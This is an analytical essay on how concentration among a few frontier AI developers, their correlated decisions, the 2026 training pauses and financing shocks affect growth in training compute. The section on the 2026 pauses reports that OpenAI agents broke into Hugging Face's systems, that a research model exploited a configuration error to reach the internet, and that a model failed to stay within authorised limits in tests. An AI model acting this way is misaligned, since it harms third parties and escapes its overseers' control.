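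Small countries have fewer firms, so shocks to individual firms average out less. *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies* (di Giovanni and Levchenko, 2012) reports that, in both its model and its data, an economy the size of Poland's or South Africa's is about twice as volatile as that of the United States. Gabaix measured concentration as the square root of the sum of firms' squared shares, where a firm's share is its sales divided by GDP. He got 5.3 per cent for the United States and 22 per cent for the average country. The corresponding figure for the five frontier developers is 47 per cent.

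Links between firms can matter even more than their size. In a VoxEU article on the sales of every French firm from 1990 to 2007, di Giovanni, Levchenko and Méjean reported that firm-specific shocks contributed about as much to the economy's fluctuations as all industry-wide and economy-wide shocks combined. About a third of that contribution came from the size of the largest firms. The rest came from firms' sales moving together, and the correlation was stronger in sectors whose firms buy more from one another. Frontier developers and their suppliers are closely linked by such purchases.

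### How correlation changes the result

A short calculation shows how the number of firms and their tendency to move together combine. Let *x*ᵢ be the percentage by which firm *i*'s compute at the end of a year differs from what everyone expected, and *w*ᵢ the firm's share of the expected total. The total then differs from expectations by the sum of all the *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Suppose that each firm's *x* has the same standard deviation *s* and that every pair of firms has the same correlation *r*. The variance of the total is

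*s*² × (sum of all *w*ᵢ²) + *r* *s*² × (sum of *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ over all pairs of different firms, counted in both orders)

Call the sum of squared shares *H*. Since the shares add up to 1, the square of their sum is also 1, and the products for different firms must add up to 1 − *H*. The variance is therefore *s*²*H* + *r* *s*²(1 − *H*), and its square root gives

volatility of the total = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*)

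For the five developers *H* is 0.22. For 1,000 firms of equal size it is 0.001.

| Correlation *r* | Five developers | 1,000 equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47*s* | 0.03*s* |
| 0.05 | 0.51*s* | 0.23*s* |
| 0.2 | 0.61*s* | 0.45*s* |
| 0.5 | 0.78*s* | 0.71*s* |
| 0.8 | 0.92*s* | 0.89*s* |

If the firms are independent, a thousand of them are about 15 times steadier than the five developers. If the correlation between firms, *r*, is 0.5, the thousand firms are only about a tenth steadier. For the five developers, shared movements account for more than half of the variance once *r* exceeds about 0.18.

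Correlation between firms also limits how much adding more of them can steady the total. If the correlation is *r*, no number of firms can make the total steadier than 1/*r* independent firms of equal size would, which is two firms at a correlation of 0.5. So if AI developers are strongly correlated, the trend would be only slightly steadier with hundreds of them than with five, and the familiar contrast between Moore's law and a few firms' spending matters much less.

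### What could measure the correlation

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Among the 100 firms in Gabaix's study, the average correlation was between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on whether he measured sales, employees or sales per employee. But those firms sold products as different as cars and groceries. Frontier developers buy from the same chipmakers and compete for the same customers, so the correlation between them is probably much higher.

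Competition for scarce chips, by contrast, lowers the correlation between developers' compute, because chips that go to one developer are unavailable to the others. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. If Google's executives gave more of that capacity to DeepMind, that one decision would raise DeepMind's compute and could lower a rival's. In the extreme case where five equal developers divide a fixed supply, the average correlation between them is −0.25, and the formula correctly gives a total that doesn't fluctuate.

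The growth rates for 2025 aren't enough to estimate *r*, which measures whether developers depart from their expected growth at the same time. All five developers grew between 3.0 and 5.7 times that year, but similar growth doesn't by itself imply a high *r*. If every developer planned to grow about fourfold and did so, there were no departures to compare. Estimating *r* takes many years of data, enough to show whether the developers' unusually good and bad years coincide.

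In 2025, the developers' growth rates were typically within a factor of 1.26 of their average, which was 4.1 times a year. If that spread reflects firm-specific surprises, a correlation of 0.5 between developers would require the industry's average growth to vary about as much from year to year, typically between about 3.3 and 5.2 times. A correlation of 0.2 would require half as much variation on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years, grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, but that is too little data to estimate how much the industry's average varies.

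Even the spread of 1.26 may be mostly estimation error. The interval for DeepMind's compute in December 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents, which is much wider than the differences between the developers' growth rates. Epoch AI based the interval partly on its estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's chips, which it calls a "fairly unprincipled guess".

Ownership data cover more periods, with quarterly figures from 2022, but they would greatly overstate the correlation between companies' purchases. Epoch AI estimates each hyperscaler's Nvidia chips by dividing Nvidia's total sales among the buyers, using shares that change little over time. Microsoft's share, for example, stays at 21 per cent of data-centre revenue through most of 2024 and 2025. The estimated purchases therefore rise and fall together even if the real ones did not.

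The companies' own quarterly accounts are a better source. Each hyperscaler reports its own capex, although Amazon's includes warehouses, and all these figures measure spending by the owners of compute rather than by the developers who use it. Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing, which should make its spending on compute public every quarter. A precise answer would still take a long time. If the true correlation between two firms' figures were 0.5, five years of quarterly data would typically give a 90% interval from about 0.15 to 0.74.

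Even a precise measure of how closely developers move together would not show where the shared movements begin. Gabaix describes a model he built with Vasco Carvalho in which every shock starts in a single firm and spreads through its customers and suppliers. More than 90 per cent of the variation in that economy would look like firms moving together. Similarly, several companies changed their plans at about the same time in response to one company's release of ChatGPT. A high correlation among developers would therefore fit both the view that they respond to shared conditions and the view that one firm leads and the rest follow.

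### When every firm slows down at once

Ordinary fluctuations barely affect the long-term trend, even when developers are strongly correlated. If each developer's compute typically misses expectations by 30 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, total compute misses them by about 23 per cent. When compute grows fourfold a year, a shortfall of that size delays growth by a little over two months, and a good year can make it up.

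A lasting break in the growth rate is much more serious. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, but each year there is a 15 per cent chance that something, such as a loss of financing or a new export rule, slows every developer to twofold growth from then on. The chance that the trend survives five years is 0.85⁵, or 0.44. If it does, compute grows by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024. If the break comes after two years, compute grows by a factor of 4² × 2³, or 128, which is one-eighth as much. A later break would give a result between the two.

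Compute grows about 545-fold over the five years when averaged across every possible date for the break. That average is a poor forecast because the only outcome near it is 512-fold growth, which requires the break to come in the fifth year and has a probability of 8 per cent. Compute is much more likely to grow either 1,024-fold or at most 256-fold.

The picture changes completely if each developer faces the same 15 per cent risk independently:

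| Who slows down | Average growth over five years | Standard deviation | Chance that total compute grows 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers together | 545× | 444× | 44% |
| Five equal developers, independently | 545× | 199× | 2% |
| 1,000 equal developers, independently | 545× | 14× | practically zero |

With a thousand independent developers, some would slow down every year, and total growth would almost certainly be close to 545-fold. A forecaster could draw a narrow band around that figure and be right. With a common break, the same band would almost always be wrong. (The table follows the developers' total compute. The record run needs only one developer to keep going.)

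Like the correlation, the 15 per cent is an assumption, and the historical record provides little evidence for estimating it. Between 2010 and 2024 the frontier trend had one clear bend, around 2018, which was milder than a fall from fourfold to twofold growth. One event in 14 years suggests a risk of about 7 per cent a year, but the 90 per cent interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 29 per cent. The chance that the trend lasts another five years could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 98 per cent.

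## What happens to the frontier when one firm changes course

When one developer slows down, the combined compute of the five grows more slowly. The record run may not change, because only one developer holds the record at a time. The effect on the record depends on whether the firm that slows down is in the lead, and by how much.

### How the gap to second place sets the delay

Suppose the leader's largest run uses *L* operations, the runner-up's uses *R*, and both have been growing by a factor of *g* a year. If the leader stops, the record stays at *L* until the runner-up reaches it. After *t* years the runner-up's runs have grown to *R* × *g*^*t*. Setting this equal to *L* gives

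delay in years = ln(*L* ÷ *R*) ÷ ln *g*

| Leader's run relative to the runner-up's | Delay at 4× a year | Delay at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 25 days | 22 days |
| 1.5× | 3.5 months | 3 months |
| 2× | 6 months | 5 months |
| 7× | 17 months | 14.5 months |

Once the runner-up has replaced the leader, the compute record grows as fast as before but stays below its old path. If the leader had been using twice as much compute as the runner-up, every later record is half as large as it would have been on the same date.

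A pause has a smaller effect. If the leader pauses and then resumes from where it stopped, the record is delayed by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-week pause delays the record by six weeks, and a two-year pause delays it by six months. A pause by a developer behind the leader doesn't delay the record unless that developer was about to take the lead.

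This assumes that the runner-up keeps increasing its training compute at its usual pace. It might speed up by hiring the leader's researchers or renting the leader's chips, or it might slow down because nobody is ahead of it. Large training runs also come months apart, so a new record may not come until the runner-up's next one.

The formula requires the sizes of two developers' runs, which developers often keep secret. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's chip stock was about 10 per cent larger than Google DeepMind's at the end of 2025, which would be a lead of 25 days if run sizes were proportional to chip stocks. But developers also use those chips for research and to serve users, so chip stocks are a poor proxy for run sizes. For example, SpaceXAI had the smallest stock of the five developers but had trained the largest known model.

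### DeepMind's Go programs

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go, using most of the compute to simulate games for them to learn from. According to estimates available in 2024, both used far more compute than other models of their time, so Epoch AI fitted the growth in training compute with and without them, using models that ranked in the top ten when they were released.

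| Fit to the running top ten | Without the two programs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| One line, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.30× a year | 5.26× a year |
| Two lines that meet at a bend, growth after the bend | 4.17× | 3.33× |
| Two lines with a jump between them, growth after the jump | 4.82× | 4.35× |

Including the two programs hardly changes a single straight trend line. If the line can bend, including them lowers the estimate of recent growth from about 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because they used so much compute near the start of the later segment that they flatten its slope. Over five years, the lower rate gives growth of about 410-fold instead of 1,260-fold.

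The lower figure is fragile, however. With the Go programs in the data, the version with a jump fits better than the version with a bend on both measures Epoch AI used, and it gives growth of 4.35 times a year. Epoch AI also later made a much lower estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. On that estimate, AlphaGo Zero used less compute than the Google translation system that held the record, so it couldn't have distorted the fit.

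If OpenAI's higher estimate is right, DeepMind's choice set the training compute record with AlphaGo Zero, and the record then took 31 months to double. AlphaGo Zero affects the estimated growth rate mostly through how the trend line is fitted. Nothing suggests that its size led other developers to scale up more slowly after 2017.

### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training, according to Transformer. It probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier, in February 2025.

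OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The article gives no total for GPT-5, and Epoch AI's two published estimates for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, differ by more than a factor of three. The evidence that compute fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stage after pretraining in which the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Most developers used to spend about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason. With these methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

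Epoch AI illustrates the saving with hypothetical figures. If a model like GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training takes many experiments, which run more slowly on larger models, and it needs data that somebody has to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

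Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve users and run experiments.

OpenAI's decision interrupted the growth in training compute for its own flagship models. xAI already held the record for training compute, so the decision didn't lower it, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have doubled it. OpenAI also didn't cut back on compute overall. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and, based on projections, $9 billion in 2025.

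Other developers also held back on training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of five times a year would have brought them to 56 times GPT-4's compute. When several companies hold back at once, a cheaper technique that all of them could use explains it better than the preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

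Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would stop being a small part of training compute within about a year. GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so the forecast remains untested.

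### The record without xAI

xAI set the last two published records, with Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. One way to judge how much this depended on a single firm is to delete its models and see what remains. The result depends on which of Epoch AI's estimates one uses. The last column below starts from each model's release and applies the delay formula at fourfold annual growth.

| Estimates used | Largest run outside xAI by July 2025 | Grok 4 relative to it | When growth from it would match Grok 4 |
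|---|---|---|---|
| Table of September 2025 | GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.4× | October 2025 |
| List of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3× | April 2026 |
| The same list, without speculative estimates | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.8× | August 2026 |

Under the first set of estimates, xAI was easy to replace. Without it, GPT-4.5 would have quadrupled Gemini Ultra's compute record in the same month that Grok 3 raised it sevenfold. In July 2025 the record would have been about half of what fourfold growth from GPT-3 predicts, a smaller shortfall than on the day before GPT-4's release. Under the last set, the record would have been about a sixth of the prediction, and no other firm would have matched Grok 4 for more than a year.

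The figure for Claude Opus 4 is a guess between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI reasoned that the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

Even the October 2025 date depends on OpenAI continuing to scale up after GPT-4.5, but its next flagship, GPT-5, was smaller. OpenAI, the nearest rival, would therefore not have taken the record by then, though another company may have done so without disclosing it. One guess, in the forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range equals Grok 4's compute. But the guess is based on the size of the clusters developers had in 2024, and neither company has confirmed it.

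xAI's two runs are the clearest of these examples of one firm moving the published record. Unlike GPT-3, though, they don't seem to have changed what other firms did. Transformer reported that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast that compute growth would become unaffordable, said xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

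You's forecast in the autumn of 2025 was that nobody would train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached that level in January 2026. He therefore expected the milestone at least a year later than the trend implied, mainly because developers needed time to build large enough data centres and had cheaper ways to improve their models.

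### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to stop some training, which looks like the most direct test of how one firm's decision affects the frontier.

OpenAI paused first, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs to test its safeguards. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost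 and delays to frontier research".

On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training again, this time for all its most capable models. It then set AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

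Anthropic's first pause was also in the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes how the company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's second pause, which delayed pretraining of its next model until at least January to improve safety and security (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January.

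| Firm | What stopped | How long | Growth missed at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | two weeks | 5% |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August | unknown |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | 4% |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | several weeks | unknown |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | 17% |

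The effect of a short delay at one firm is far too small to see on a graph of training compute. If Anthropic trains its planned model six weeks late without changing it, the model's point will be 15 per cent lower relative to the trend than if it had been trained on schedule. Even Epoch AI's more confident estimates have an error band of a factor of three in either direction. Anthropic also keeps receiving chips during the delay, so it could start a larger run in January and end up no lower relative to the trend.

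Amodei considers six weeks a long time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which seems to refer to what their models can do. If the same is true of compute, a three-month lead at fourfold annual growth means the leader's largest run is about 1.4 times the size of the runner-up's, and a pause by the leader, however long, could delay the next record by at most three months.

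A delay that recurs with every model could slow growth as well as postpone it. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. If Anthropic doubled the size of its runs every six months and each wait pushed the next run back by two weeks, its runs would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 4-fold. The true effect is probably much smaller, since other research can continue during the wait.

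### Models that developers hold back

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had presumably used most of the training compute by then, but the run may never appear in public databases, because they record models that developers have announced.

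A late release can also make a company appear to slow down when it has not used any less compute. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic's delay, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. At fourfold annual growth, the trend rises by about 60 per cent in four months, so a model released that late looks smaller relative to the trend than it would have without the delay.

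### Whether anyone filled the gap

Amodei's own theory is that rivals will copy a cautious company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt a responsible practice once job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. According to the replaceability claim, rivals will instead continue and take the paused company's place.

The summer pauses fit neither prediction well. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs 13 days apart, but each had its own security problems to fix, so the pauses look more like responses to similar circumstances than imitation. The runner-up also can't be relied on to keep the record growing if it stops at the same time as the leader. The delay then depends on how far behind the third firm is.

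OpenAI had resumed training weeks before Anthropic postponed its pretraining. OpenAI responded to Amodei's essay within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people but announced no new pause.

New models kept coming out after OpenAI's September pause began. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later and two more models on 9 November. But Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before the pause, so the launch doesn't show that it sped up to take advantage. Spending is slightly better evidence of what firms did at the time, and it didn't fall. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter of its own first pause. Most of the money would have gone on capacity Anthropic had ordered earlier,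 though, so even this is weak evidence of how it responded.

Outsiders can't check how long training stopped. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still argues that the delay was real, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. After the summer pauses, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, as wanting slowdowns that others could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions".

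The effect of the 2026 pauses on the record is unknown because neither company has published the information needed to measure it, including which company was in the lead, by how much, and whether its next run was smaller or only delayed. Even the developers may not know how they compare with one another, since OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

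OpenAI has started to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changes over time. A long pause might appear as a flat stretch in these figures. But perplexity also falls when algorithms improve, so the figures alone won't show how much compute a run used.

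## How a financing shock would reach training compute

A financing shock begins when investors pay less for AI companies' shares or lenders charge them more to borrow. Training runs shrink only after cloud companies lower their spending plans, order fewer chips and open fewer data centres. Frontier developers then find less capacity to rent than they had planned on, and must either shrink a training run or cut something else.

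### How long each step takes

Market prices can change a weak borrower's plans within weeks. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 40 per cent in the month to 10 November 2026. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Nishant and Valetkevitch, 2026) reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. Five days later, the company ruled out issuing unsecured debt while yields were so high, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges*.

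CoreWeave did not cut its spending, though. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* reports that its quarterly capex had just risen from $9.4 billion to $14.5 billion, and that the company raised the bottom of its target range for the year to $37 billion. Customers had promised $9 billion in deposits and advance payments over the next three months.

The later steps are slower. Hyperscalers update their spending forecasts once a quarter. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Installing chips is a small part of that wait. CoreWeave took about three months to go from delivery to first revenue in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. Training and refining a model then takes several more months.

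On these figures, a sell-off in October 2026 could change the hyperscalers' plans in January 2027, the capacity available to rent in the first half of 2028, and finished models in the second half of 2028. The effect would take longer to appear if the cancelled projects were chip factories or power plants, which have longer lead times.

A shock can also arrive sooner. Anthropic's largest contracts with SpaceX will soon be cancellable at 90 days' notice, and a data centre that is still being planned can lose its backer at any time. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would no longer fund a $10 billion Oracle data centre in Michigan, according to City AM's *US tech stocks tumble after data centre setback sparks investor concerns*.

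### The sell-off of October 2026

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their results at the end of October. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives the same totals. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the spending at just over $210 billion, mainly because it includes equipment that Amazon acquired through leases.

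Three of the four had negative free cash flow, which means that their capex exceeded the cash their businesses generated.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow | 2026 forecast in July | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn | $175bn | $170bn |
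| Meta | $35bn | −$2.1bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $207bn | −$26bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The forecasts barely changed. Microsoft lowered its forecast because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon and Alphabet both expected to spend considerably more in 2027.

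This is weak evidence that capex can withstand falling share prices. The companies gave these forecasts in the same announcements that set off the sell-off, so they could not have been responding to it. They had also spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so less than a third of the year's total could still change. Investors also had other complaints, such as slower growth in Google's search business and Amazon's weak forecast for holiday sales.

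Alphabet's experience in July is a better test. Its shares fell 7 per cent the day after it raised its spending forecast for the year to as much as $205 billion, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*. Three months later, it had not changed the forecast.

On 5 November, after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 per cent, losing $2.5 trillion in value, according to Lee's *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in a Bank of America survey that month expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. But IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* still gave essentially the October forecasts on 21 November. The companies' next quarterly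 results, early in 2027, will be their first regular chance to revise their plans in response to the sell-off.

Total capex could also hold steady while a company prepares for slower growth. About 75 per cent of Microsoft's third-quarter capex went on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期*. Total spending rose about 30 per cent, so spending on buildings and other long-lived assets must have fallen by roughly a third. Part of this fall may be due to the late deliveries, and Microsoft can rent buildings from others. Still, a company that wanted to protect this year's computing power and accept less in 2028 would change its spending in the same way.

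### From profits to outside money

The four companies had $209 billion left after capex in the year to September 2025 and, according to Fitzgerald, $62 billion a year later. If Oracle is included, the hyperscalers spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its own spending, and the other four were about $50 billion short combined.

The firms can draw on savings for a while, but they are also turning to investors. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering a $95 billion sale. Oracle expects to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity. SpaceX, which went public in June, plans to increase its capex from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's forecast that Alphabet,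 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, a third of it beyond the cash their businesses generate. The spending forecast looks low, since the four expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026 alone.

A lower share price does little by itself to stop a very large company from raising money. Alphabet's 13 per cent fall cut its market value by $500 billion, from roughly $3.8 trillion to $3.3 trillion. Raising $85 billion would have meant selling new shares worth 2.2 per cent of the company at the old price, or 2.5 per cent at the new one. Alphabet could still have raised the money, though its executives might cut spending to please shareholders.

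CoreWeave is in a much weaker position. In November its shares were worth about $27 billion, less than it planned to spend on capex that year, and it had $46.9 billion of debt. Faisal (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* that its quarterly interest bill of $846 million was more than twice its adjusted operating income, and that almost $11 billion of debt falls due in 2027. CoreWeave can keep building only while lenders accept its customers' contracts as security.

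A decision by one supplier, Nvidia, could also affect many of these smaller companies at once. Nvidia has invested in cloud companies, rented capacity from them and guaranteed some of their purchases. In November its interim chief, Colette Kress, promised to scrutinise such support more strictly. According to *Nvidia dreht den Geldhahn zu?*, an article on a German stock-market site, one analyst expects Nvidia to scale back a programme for financing $500 billion of chip purchases. Dependence on the same investors also makes companies more likely to cut back together.

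### How exposed Anthropic and OpenAI are

Anthropic went public on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off. Prospective buyers had valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October. After the Nasdaq fell on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The offering raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At $1.1 trillion, the same number of shares would have raised about $60 billion. The sell-off lowered the price Anthropic could expect for its shares, but investors were still willing to buy them.

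Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven make chips or sell computing capacity, so about a quarter of the total raised came from companies that benefit when Anthropic buys more compute. A slump in AI spending would reduce both their income and their reason to invest.

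Anthropic's current revenue nearly covers its costs. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). It needs outside money mainly for the computing capacity it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October.

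The share sales give Anthropic some protection. It had $131 billion on hand before them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. With roughly $105 billion more, it could pay for those five deals for more than two years even if it earned nothing.

OpenAI has depended more on investors than Anthropic has. According to leaked accounts described by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. OpenAI has since told investors that its annualised revenue has reached $50 billion, but it was still seeking new funding in October and may not go public until 2027. If investors lost interest before then, OpenAI would probably have to change its plans sooner than Anthropic.

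Cash does not protect a developer from its suppliers' financial problems. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of the companies building its capacity depend on outside financing, and that without it the capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A loss of confidence in CoreWeave or another supplier could therefore reduce Anthropic's compute even if Anthropic had plenty of money.

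### Commitments and what they protect

Long contracts keep companies spending after investors change their minds. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic's confidential prospectus in September listed at least $518 billion of planned infrastructure spending. Anthropic had committed about 80 per cent of that to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, under contracts that it could not cancel or that required payment whether or not it used the capacity. Later estimates of the total run from $542 billion to nearly $900 billion, probably because Anthropic kept signing deals and sources count them differently.

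Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its expected capex for 2026. The total includes energy and inventory for the TPU systems it sells, so not all of it will add to Google's own compute.

These contracts make a small cut less likely, but they could make a large one worse. A company with flexible plans can order a little less each quarter, but one with mostly fixed spending has to keep paying in full until it renegotiates or defaults. It can also pay for equipment that never gives it any compute. CNA's *CoreWeave sparks AI cloud stock rally* reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank wrote off $3.7 billion in November for non-refundable payments on equipment to power its American data centres.

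### Moving chips between uses

A developer whose compute stops growing can still enlarge its training runs by taking chips from research or from serving users. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so OpenAI could have doubled the compute for those runs by cutting its other research computing by about a tenth. In 2025 it could also have taken compute from serving users, which used about half of its total.

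If OpenAI had put all its 2024 research compute into final training runs, those runs would have been about ten times larger, which is equivalent to roughly 20 months of fourfold annual growth. No developer would go that far, because it needs experiments to decide how to train its next model, but it could still enlarge its final runs substantially without more total compute.

A company short of cash might well move chips from training to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 66 per cent of its compute budget on training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent on serving customers. It spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers who brought in $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar. Demand also exceeded what it could supply. The next dollar spent on serving might earn less than the average, but serving more customers would still be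 the quickest way for Anthropic to raise cash from chips it already had. Training compute could then fall even while the company's total compute kept growing.

### If spending stopped growing

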